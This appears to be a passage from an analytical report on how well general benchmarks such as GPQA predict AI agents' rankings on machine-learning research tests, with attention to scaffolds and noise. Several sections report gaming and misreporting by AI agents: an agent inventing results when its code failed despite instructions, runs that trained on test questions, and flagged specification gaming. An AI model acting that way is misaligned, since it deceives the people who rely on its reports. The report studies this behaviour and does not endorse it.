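Developers also run MLE-bench themselves, with their own setups. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 30 of the smaller and faster competitions and found that GPT-5.5 did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also tested the models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5%, no significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. On 20 harder problems, each of which had held up a major project by at least a day, the best of three models was the older GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%. That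 is only about one problem in 20, so the ranking on this test means little. The MLE-bench and debugging results still suggest that one model can be clearly ahead of another at Kaggle competitions but about level with it at debugging research code.

### CORE-Bench and the choice of scaffold

The largest set of models tested on research work with a common scaffold comes from *CORE-Bench* (Siegel et al., 2024), a reproduction test with three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent gets only a paper's released code. It has to install the necessary software, run the code, and use the output and figures to answer questions about the results. It doesn't have to write a new implementation, which PaperBench requires, or search for a better method, which MLE-bench requires.

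*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from a research group at Princeton University, ran this level on 45 papers with two scaffolds, one made for the benchmark (CORE-Agent) and one general-purpose. Princeton University's *CORE-Agent* lists results for 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting, from 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.1.

The leaderboard has no general benchmark scores for these models, and the scores developers published at launch would be a poor match. Princeton limited most non-OpenAI models to between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning, while developers usually allow much more when they report GPQA results. An exact correlation would therefore compare scores obtained under different reasoning limits.

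However, some models outscored others with stronger general ability. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 33.3%, while OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5, which are much stronger on tests such as GPQA, scored 24.4% and 26.7%. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically to reason, scored 6.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 17.8%. With 45 papers, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 7 points, so any one of these reversals could be due to chance.

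A general benchmark is worth using only if it predicts scores better than release date does. Across the 17 models, with one setting for each, the rank correlation between release month and CORE-Agent score is 0.46, with an interval from just below zero to 0.77. A general benchmark might well do better, since some of the worst predictions from release date are for small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which were recent but scored only 11.1%. A general benchmark would probably have ranked them lower than release date does.

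General benchmark performance might be less good at predicting differences between developers. Claude models took the top five places, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, outscored GPT-5, released that August. This resembles the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in agentic benchmarks. The results could also mean that the CORE-Agent scaffold suits Claude models, just as the second PaperBench scaffold suited OpenAI models.

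The choice of scaffold affects rankings less across a wide range of models than among similar ones. Fourteen of the models also ran with Princeton's general-purpose scaffold, and their order correlates at 0.86 with their order under CORE-Agent. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* also lists scores for four Claude models with a third scaffold, which gives a very different result. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, built that scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

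| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 46.7 |

On the same papers, the best of the four models with CORE-Agent is the worst with Claude Code, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.2. As with PaperBench, any claim about how well GPQA predicts the ranking has to specify the scaffold.

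When the Princeton group checked Opus 4.5's answers under Claude Code by hand and corrected several grading errors, its score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%, and the group declared the benchmark solved. The correction is as large as many of the gaps between models on the leaderboard. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also points out that the benchmark's papers all come from CodeOcean, a service for publishing runnable code, and that this favours projects that were already reproducible. A model may do well on these and still struggle with the disordered code that accompanies many papers.

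Results in Princeton University's *HAL* hint that SWE-bench Verified may predict performance on CORE-Bench better than USACO, a set of competitive programming puzzles. The leaders on a small version of SWE-bench Verified were Claude Sonnet 4.5, at two reasoning settings, and Opus 4.1. With CORE-Agent, these ranked first, second and seventh of the 24 combinations on CORE-Bench. The leaders on USACO were GPT-5 and two settings of o4-mini, and the best of those ranked only twelfth on CORE-Bench. This makes sense, because getting someone else's code to run is more like repairing software than solving puzzles. But the top three entries on each list aren't enough to establish a correlation.

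### RE-Bench and newer engineering tests

RE-Bench, from METR, allows the closest comparison with human experts. Each of its seven open-ended research-engineering tasks gives the agent a working solution to improve as much as it can. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so results on very different tasks can be averaged. On most tasks, the agent can check its score as it works. Starace and colleagues contrast this with PaperBench, which provides no such feedback and for which, they argue, no simple scoring function could capture all the work involved.

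Immediate feedback might make RE-Bench scores easier to predict from general ability, because a model can make up for poor judgement by trying many variations. It might also make them harder to predict, if persistence matters more than knowledge. There is no adequate table of models' scores on a common scaffold to test either idea. The one pattern RE-Bench shares with PaperBench is that agents did better than people at first but fell behind when both had more time. Short and long time limits may therefore test different abilities, and the correlation with GPQA could differ between them.

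PostTrainBench, a newer test, comes closer to the work of an AI developer. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets a small base language model, one powerful graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model by further training. The agent chooses its own data and methods and has no starter code, so the test requires more planning than most Kaggle competitions. The final score averages the results of four such models on seven benchmarks.

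### Knowledge, coding and terminal tests in 2026

For the strongest current models, the evidence on engineering and replication is indirect, because none of the sources below has an adequate table of general and research scores for the same models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares up to six recent models on dozens of benchmarks, but not on MLE-bench, CORE-Bench, PaperBench or RE-Bench. The public leaderboards for MLE-bench and CORE-Bench don't list general benchmark scores, and Princeton has stopped adding new models to the CORE-Bench leaderboard.

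In OpenAI's table, the closest substitutes for a test of machine learning research are Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, and Terminal-Bench Science, a related test of scientific work. Both require an agent to run programs and respond to the results, as research evaluations do. The table below compares them with GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and two coding benchmarks.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | DeepSWE | FrontierCode Main | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science |
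|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 57.2 | 74.1 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | – | 72.7 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 22.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 63.8 | 69.9 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | – | 73.8 | 43.6 | 19.1 | – |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is second on GPQA Diamond but last by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are tied on GPQA but more than 22 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science. The rank correlations are below, with the number of models in brackets.

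| Predictor | With Terminal-Bench 4.0 | With Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.06 (6) | 0.67 (5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.40 (4) | −0.40 (4) |
| DeepSWE | 0.03 (6) | 0.40 (5) |
| FrontierCode Main | 0.49 (6) | −0.30 (5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 0.90 (5) |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the best predictor of Terminal-Bench Science, as expected if similarity to the target matters most. The two coding benchmarks predict no better than GPQA. Each has a moderate positive correlation with one of the terminal tests and almost no correlation, or a negative one, with the other. These results give some support for using a terminal test as a stand-in for agentic scientific work, but none for using an arbitrary coding test.

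This support is weak. With only five models, the interval around the correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.09 to 0.99, and the two terminal tests may share features that a research evaluation lacks. OpenAI also reports results for three of the models on an internal set of data science tasks, which are probably closer to machine learning engineering. Astra scored 40.9%, Fable 5 34.7% and Sol 30.5%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranks the three in the same order, while GPQA ranks Sol above Fable 5. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

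The correlations for GPQA are low partly because the models' scores fall in a narrow range near the maximum. All six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. A single run at 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so another run could easily rank the models differently. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same models' scores span nearly 39 points. GPQA Diamond may once have reflected differences in research ability, but its scores now leave very little room for such differences to appear among the leading models.

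## Model rankings on open-ended research tasks

A Kaggle competition gives an agent a target, and PaperBench gives it both a target and a method. In open-ended research, the agent also has to decide what to try. General benchmarks don't test this, so they might predict open-ended research results less well. The rank correlations below again compare published research scores with the GPQA Diamond scores that developers announced for their models.

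### Tasks that call for a new method

In *MLRC-BENCH*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) turned seven competitions from machine learning conferences into tasks for agents. One task is to predict rainfall from satellite data. Another, machine unlearning, is to remove the effect of some training data from an image model while preserving what it learned from the rest. Zhang and colleagues chose problems that they thought required more than tuning a standard method.

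The agent starts with a task description and a simple working solution, and usually has five hours to improve it. It can test its changes on development data, and the version that does best there is then scored on hidden test data. The score is 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline), so the starting solution gets 0 and the best human competitor gets 100.

Five models ran in the same scaffold. Each had eight attempts per task, and only the best counted. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

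| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average score | Average without machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | −5.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 65 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human. The rank correlation with GPQA is −0.41 (counting Claude and Gemini as tied), but this depends heavily on Claude's score of −94.7 on machine unlearning. Claude scored so low because its solution treated forgetting and remembering as separate goals. Without that task, Claude rises from last to second and the correlation becomes −0.05. o3-mini is then the only model far out of place, as it was on PaperBench, and the other four follow their GPQA order. That agreement is weak evidence, because it requires dropping one of the seven tasks and one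 of the five models after seeing the results.

These agents also seem to have struggled more with carrying out ideas than with coming up with them. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from published papers and winning competitors, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5, although the human ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would make reasonable progress. In the best agent's logs, 11.5% of steps failed because the model gave a tool the wrong arguments, and the agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it encountered when running code.

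*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) provides no starter code. Each of its 20 tasks, taken from 17 machine learning papers, specifies a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. The agent has 24 hours on one graphics processor to train a model that does well on that measure. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published human result. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

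Lupidi and colleagues ran six models at least ten times per task, more than in most research evaluations. The table shows the four OpenAI models with two scaffolds. One scaffold allowed a single attempt, and the other searched through many solutions, repeatedly improving the best so far.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Single attempt | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
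| gpt-oss-20b | 72 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

With a single attempt, the research scores were in the same order as the GPQA scores. With search, gpt-oss-20b's score rose fivefold and matched those of the two models above it, while GPT-4o remained behind. Search apparently made up for the smaller model's weaker first attempts. The other two models, Meta's CWM and Mistral's Devstral, scored below GPT-4o with both scaffolds. With a third scaffold, which worked on one solution step by step, CWM scored well above GPT-4o (0.30 to 0.18).

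In four tasks, at least one run beat the best published human result. The winning solutions were mostly good engineering with known methods. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the best human result was 85%, from 2020, and the agent scored 88% by training a newer language model in the usual way. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the agent scored 93.1% by combining two existing models, while the published method used one model and scored 90.5%. An agent can do well on such tasks without inventing a method, so they are closer to engineering tests than their description suggests.

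### Ideas, experiments and judges

Scoring proposing and executing separately is a better way to see whether models rank differently on the two. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this with 201 tasks based on machine learning workshop topics. Six models proposed an idea for every task, and two language models judged the ideas on a scale of 1 to 10.

Average idea scores ranged from 7.68 for Ministral-8B, a small model, to 8.11 for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. If Ministral is last on GPQA, as its size suggests, the rank correlation between GPQA and idea scores is 0.81 using Anthropic's GPQA score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 0.55 using its score with extended reasoning. For detailed proposals, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.84, respectively. The GPQA ranking therefore matched the rankings on ideas and proposals fairly well, although the five larger models'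 idea scores were within 0.15 points of each other.

Models can't be compared this way on experiments, because Chen and colleagues tested only one agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, its code failed to run and it made up plausible numbers instead, even when its instructions forbade this.

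Three models also produced complete papers on the same ten tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.70, o4-mini 3.95 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.75, the reverse of their GPQA order. This is weak evidence that general scores stop predicting research performance once experiments are involved, because Claude Code ran the experiments for all three models. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each graded its own papers along with its competitors'. With only three models, the reversal could also easily be due to chance.

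Language models are appealing as judges because open-ended work has no answer key. Chen and colleagues checked their judge against ten people who had reviewed for major machine learning conferences. The judge's scores differed from a human reviewer's by about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other, and the gap between these two levels of disagreement was not statistically significant on any of five criteria. Matching the agreement between humans is a modest standard because reviewers often disagree, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

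Zhang and colleagues compared a judge's ratings with measured performance. They had o1 rate the agents' solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including innovativeness. The innovativeness ratings had a rank correlation of −0.06 with performance on the competition's own measure, and hiding the code from o1 made little difference.

New ideas can fail, so novelty and performance need not go together. Most solutions also barely improved on the baseline, which left little success to predict. Even so, a model that a judge ranks high for novelty may be no better at finding methods that work. A judge can agree with human reviewers about how a paper reads without being able to tell whether its method performs well.

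### Recent models on PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), in which agents improve small base models by further training, offers a much better comparison of recent models. It lists 22 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting. The table below shows ten of the models, leaving out OpenAI's Codex versions and several weaker open models.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond (%) | PostTrainBench (%) |
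|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 94.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 92.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.3 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 89.9 | 16.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 87.6 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 87.0 | 17.1 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 86.0 | 13.9 |
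| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 83.4 | 9.9 |

Across ten models, the rank correlation between GPQA and PostTrainBench scores is 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.95. The rank correlation between release date and PostTrainBench scores is only 0.38. All ten models came out within about six months, so progress over time can't account for most of the agreement between the two benchmarks. This is the clearest sign so far that a general benchmark can rank models on research work better than their release dates do.

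The scaffold may explain some of the result. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose scaffold in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7%, compared with 19.7% in OpenAI's own. Without those two models, the correlation falls to 0.71 for GPQA and rises to 0.50 for release date, which leaves a much smaller advantage. (Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran in OpenCode and still came second.)

A tester could have used GPQA to rule out the weakest of these models but not to pick the strongest. Among the five models that score above 91% on GPQA, the correlation with PostTrainBench is −0.10, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest GPQA score but the best research score.

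PostTrainBench may also demand little original research. Agents can choose any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training the model on examples of good answers) and spent their effort on the data and settings. Much of the gain came from teaching the small models to answer in the right format. Without training, the same base models score 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples, and only four of the ten agents in the table beat that score.

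The score also depends on following the rules. If an automated judge finds that an agent trained on test questions or substituted another model, that run gets the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues report 12 such flags in 84 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus might have led by more if it had followed the rules. GPQA does not test whether a model follows rules like these.

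Scores have risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a new scaffold for the same test, reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 31.7% for GLM-5.2. With the new scaffold, GLM-5.2 reaches 39.0%, higher than the other three models' scores.

The ranking also depends on a single task. GPT-5.6 Sol's trained models scored 94% on function calling (producing correctly formatted requests to software), while Kimi K3's scored 10%. Without that task, Kimi K3 would rank first among the four agents that didn't use the new scaffold, with about 34%, ahead of Sol and Opus 4.8 with about 32% each. *TrainExplorer* gives no general scores for these agents, but no general score could predict the rankings both with and without function calling.

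### Research tests that disagree with each other

In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve 20 published machine learning systems for scientific problems. Claude Opus 4.6 improved them by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. Both Claude models score lower than the other two on GPQA, and the rank correlation between GPQA score and average improvement is −0.6.

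But this ranking is fragile because it relies on averages. Two of the 20 tasks account for more than half of Opus's total improvement, and Sonnet was the best agent on nine tasks while Opus was the best on six. On PostTrainBench, Sonnet is the weakest of the same four models. The rank correlation between the two research tests is only 0.4, so a general benchmark that matched one of them perfectly would match the other poorly.

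Larger differences between models are easier to detect. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with human-built systems on six tasks in AI development, including training a language model and serving it to users. Proprietary agents averaged 1.01, and open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download, averaged 0.53. On the post-training task, however, the top three agents scored 0.533, 0.530 and 0.517, and none of them had a statistically significant difference from the human-built system's 0.539.

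### How noise weakens a correlation

Two research tests may rank models differently because they measure different abilities or because one or both are noisy. Noise in either test lowers the observed correlation between them, an effect called attenuation.

Suppose each observed score is a model's true score plus random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they don't change how the two tests vary together, on average. But they do increase the spread of each test's scores, and a correlation is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The observed correlation is therefore

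*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test).

If a general benchmark has a reliability of 0.95, a research evaluation has a reliability of 0.50, and their true correlation is 0.80, the observed correlation would be about 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.50) = 0.55. Without correcting for measurement error, general ability would appear to explain 30% of the variance in research ability (0.55²) instead of 64% (0.80²).

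A reliability of 0.50 is realistic, judging by the ten configurations in PostTrainBench that had three complete runs each. The variance between their average scores is 7.6, and the variance between runs of the same configuration averages 6.4. Averaging three runs reduces the run-to-run variance to 6.4 / 3 = 2.1, which leaves about 5.4 for real differences between configurations. The reliability of a three-run average is then 5.4 / 7.6, or about 0.72, and that of a single run is 5.4 / (5.4 + 6.4), or about 0.46. A true correlation of 0.80 with the same general benchmark would appear as about 0.66 with three runs and 0.53 with one.

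These values apply to a group of fairly similar configurations. The ten models in the PostTrainBench table are more spread out, so the same amount of noise matters less and reliability is at least 0.7. Comparing only the leading models therefore weakens a correlation both by restricting the range and by making the research scores less reliable.

Runs can vary so much because one early decision may use up most of an agent's time. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes six preliminary runs of Claude Fable 5 on a similar task. In one, the agent spent about 72% of its time investigating why training was slow and had only 83 minutes left for training and evaluation. In another, it far outscored Claude Opus 4.6, so someone who saw only one run could easily misjudge the model.

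Having few tasks causes the same problem, because a model may happen to suit some of them. In MLRC-Bench, the five models' scores on the seven tasks agree so poorly that Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability, is below zero. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't fix this. The average scores offer no evidence of a shared research ability that GPQA could have predicted, so the correlation of −0.41 shows very little about whether GPQA predicts research ability.

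Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula can correct for attenuation. In the example, this turns 0.55 back into 0.80. But the correction also magnifies chance errors, and can even produce a correlation above 1. It can't change a correlation's sign, so PostTrainBench's −0.10 among the leading models would only become more negative.

Language-model judges can add systematic bias, which the formula doesn't cover. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise from random variation in a judge's scores. With 201 tasks, the average idea scores in MLR-Bench probably have standard errors of only about 0.02 points, so their reliability is high. But if a judge consistently gives higher scores to a certain style or to its own writing, averaging doesn't remove that bias, which can raise the correlation with a general benchmark as easily as lower it.

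## Experiments that change the agent or the training but keep the test

A model's general score stays the same when the scaffold changes, so it can't account for differences in the research score between scaffolds. Suppose a model scores 10% on a research evaluation in one scaffold and 34% in another. Any formula that converts general scores into research scores predicts the same score for both, and even the best compromise, 22%, is off by 12 points in each case.

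Experiments that change only one part of the setup can measure the size of this effect. They can also show whether a scaffold raises or lowers all models' scores together, which would make estimates of research scores inaccurate but leave the models in the same order.

### Two models in two scaffolds

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) turns 48 machine learning papers with public code into tasks. The agent receives the paper, code, dataset and published result, and a run succeeds if it beats that result by any margin. The benchmark includes only projects that a person could set up in 15 to 20 minutes, so it leaves out the messiest code that researchers encounter.

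They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in two scaffolds. The first, Modular, is a standard tool-using agent that they adapted from METR's work on RE-Bench. They designed the second, ARG, which explores several candidate solutions, continues from the promising ones, backtracks from the others and prompts the model to analyse its failures. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Attempts per task | Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Leader |
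|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 6 hours | Modular | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude by 15.1 |
| Four of 6 hours | ARG | 30.2 | 33.9 | GPT-5 by 3.7 |
| Two of 12 hours | Modular | 22.9 | 15.6 | Claude by 7.3 |
| Two of 12 hours | ARG | 19.8 | 49.0 | GPT-5 by 29.2 |

The models' developers reported GPQA Diamond scores of about 86% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Sonnet 4, so GPQA ranks the two models correctly with the ARG scaffold but not with Modular. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by 24.5 points in the six-hour runs and 33.4 points in the twelve-hour runs, more than the gap between the models with either scaffold. Claude scored 5.7 points higher with ARG than with Modular in the six-hour runs and 3.1 points lower in the twelve-hour runs.

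The difference in how the two models responded to ARG is unlikely to be due to chance. In the six-hour runs, switching to ARG shifted the gap between them by 18.8 points in GPT-5's favour, with a standard error of about 6.5 based on the per-task results. GPT-5's six-hour lead with ARG is less certain, at 3.7 points with a standard error of 3.3.

GPT-5 didn't gain by producing more text, either. It used about 11 million tokens per six-hour run with Modular and 10 million with ARG, and its ARG runs finished sooner, in an average of 2.4 hours compared with 4.2. Claude used eight times as many tokens with ARG but gained much less than GPT-5. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test ARG's components separately, so we don't know which ones helped GPT-5. They also adjusted ARG's settings to suit the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

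### Runs that game the specification

Some of the successes may be specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended work, for example by writing code that returns a made-up accuracy figure. Moukpe and colleagues looked for this by running automatic checks on the code, training logs and saved models, and by having a language model read the record of each run.

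With Modular, the checks for gaming flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs, compared with 10.9% and 9.4% for GPT-5. They flagged no ARG runs. But the researchers didn't measure how often the checks miss gaming or flag honest work, so the absence of flags doesn't prove that the ARG runs were clean.

The published success rates seem to include some flagged runs. On one task, detecting faulty industrial products, all four of Claude's six-hour Modular runs are listed as both successes and gaming. The results don't give the overlap for every task, but they allow a worst-case calculation that assumes as many flagged runs as possible counted as successes and removes those runs.

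| Modular runs | Claude, published (%) | Claude, worst case (%) | GPT-5, published (%) | GPT-5, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24.5 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 12 hours | 22.9 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

Claude keeps its lead in the six-hour runs, but GPT-5 moves ahead in the twelve-hour runs. Whether GPQA ranks the two models correctly at twelve hours could therefore depend on how the graders count gamed runs. But the true overlap may be much smaller than the worst case, and even the published twelve-hour gap is small enough to be due to chance.

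### Search methods on MLE-bench

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates two of a scaffold's many design choices, the search policy and the operators, on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench. The paper describes an agent as a search through candidate programs. The search policy chooses which program to work on next, and the operators are the prompts that tell the model to draft, debug or improve a program.

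AIDE, the scaffold that Chan and colleagues used, searches greedily by picking the program with the best validation score (its score on data held back from training) and trying to improve it. Toledo and colleagues also tried evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which explore more alternatives. They found that AIDE's operators, rather than its search policy, limited its performance. They designed new operators that prompt the model for simple programs first and more complex ones later, show it only the most relevant earlier attempts, and encourage reasoning models to think at length.

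The best combination of operators and policy raised the medal rate from the previous best of 39.6% to 47.7%, and a rerun with newer software reached 55%. The computing environment mattered too. AIDE did 10.68 points better in Toledo and colleagues' environment than Chan and colleagues had reported.

The agents lost more medals by failing to submit their best program than they gained from the new design. An agent can't see the test data, so it submits the program with the best validation score. If it had submitted the one with the best test score, its medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher. Some of that loss is unavoidable, but part of a researcher's job is to judge whether a good result will hold up on new data, and general benchmarks don't measure this.

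Gaps between models can be smaller than these effects. *MARS* (2026), which introduces another scaffold for MLE-bench, also reports results for AIDE with two Google models in the same environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 15.6% of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 17.8%. The scores are consistent with 45 attempts per agent, so the difference is about one medal, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview is clearly stronger on GPQA. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also submitted valid files less often (in 55.6% of attempts, compared with 68.9%).

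On the official leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.3% with the Famou-Agent scaffold and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 40.0% with the Leeroo scaffold, about 18 and 22 points higher than the same models scored with AIDE. Other teams produced those entries on their own machines, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole difference.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) uses a larger sample from software repair, comparing SWE-bench leaderboard entries that share a model or a scaffold. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points, while the median gap between the best and worst model in one scaffold was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores span 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. However, teams choose which combinations to submit, and even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold on different dates differed by a median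 of 5.4 points.

A search strategy that works well on one set of research tasks may not work well on another. *FML-bench* (2025) found that agents exploring a wider range of solutions did better on eight machine learning problems. *FML-bench* (2026), a later version with 18 tasks, found no significant link between the diversity of solutions and final performance. In that version, a simple greedy agent came close to the best tree-search agent. The later version suggests that greedy search works well when improvements are easy to find, and broader search does when they are rare. If so, a scaffold's advantage depends partly on the tasks, so no single correction for the scaffold would work across research evaluations.

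### More time or more attempts

DeltaML-Bench allowed 24 hours per task, split into either four six-hour attempts or two twelve-hour ones. With ARG, switching from four attempts to two raised GPT-5's success rate per run from 33.9% to 49.0%. But with fewer attempts, the number of tasks it solved at least once fell from 30 to 27, while Claude's fell from 28 to 13. GPT-5 therefore solved almost the same number of tasks as Claude with four attempts, but about twice as many with two.

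The schedule didn't change which model led in either scaffold, at least in the published success rates. It did change the size of the lead, which matters for estimating scores. That change is hard to attribute to the time limit because the number of attempts also changed and the agents often stopped early. Claude's ARG runs averaged 1.7 hours under the six-hour limit and only 0.8 hours under the twelve-hour limit.

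Other results suggest that extra computing doesn't reliably help. The 2026 version of *FML-bench* found no significant association between how much computing an agent used and how well it performed. In preliminary runs, Toledo and colleagues cut the time limit for each code execution from nine hours to four and saw no difference in performance. Neither result shows how the ranking of models changes with the budget, which would require running many models at several budgets.

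### Whether a shared scaffold keeps models in order

A defender of general benchmarks could accept all these effects and still argue that models stay in roughly the same order when they share a scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) makes this case with a simple formula, in which *x* is a model's average score in existing scaffolds and *y* its score in a new one:

*y* = α*x* + β + error.

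If α is positive and the errors are small compared with the gaps between models, the models keep the same ranking even though every score changes. The paper finds that this approximately holds and gives two reasons to expect this. A scaffold can hardly raise a weak model above a far stronger one on a difficult test, and scaffolds designed around one developer's models may be a minority.

The SWE-bench data offer some support. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fitted each of 20 scores as the sum of one number for the scaffold and one for the model, which explained 98.9% of the variance. If the fit were perfect, every scaffold would rank the models in the same order. But a fit with 16 adjustable numbers would explain about 79% of the variance in 20 random scores. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 95%, which is still high. However, the fitted differences between models span 47.9 points,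 so errors of a few points could change the order of closely matched models without affecting the fit much.

The argument about weak models also does not account for scaffolds that hold a strong model back, as the Modular scaffold did to GPT-5 in DeltaML-Bench. Each comparison there gave both models the same scaffold, but which model ranked higher still changed with the scaffold, as it did on PaperBench.

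Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the problem across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They split the variation in results into parts: lasting differences between models (*M*), models suiting particular tasks (*MT*), models suiting particular scaffolds (*MS*), and a remainder (*E*). The reliability of a model ranking based on *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds is then

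*M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*)).

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves *MS*/*s* unchanged. If *M* is 1 and *MS* is 0.5, reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, however many tasks are added. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.89. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

The leaderboards ranked specific combinations of model and scaffold very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but ranked the models themselves less reliably (0.148 to 0.841). A general benchmark score describes a model, so it can predict only the part of an agent's performance that is due to the model and stays the same across scaffolds.

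Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well models' scores under two scaffolds agree when the tasks are the same. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. If scores follow a bell curve, two scaffolds would put a random pair of models in the same order about 82% of the time on CORE-Bench and 55% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 50% by chance.

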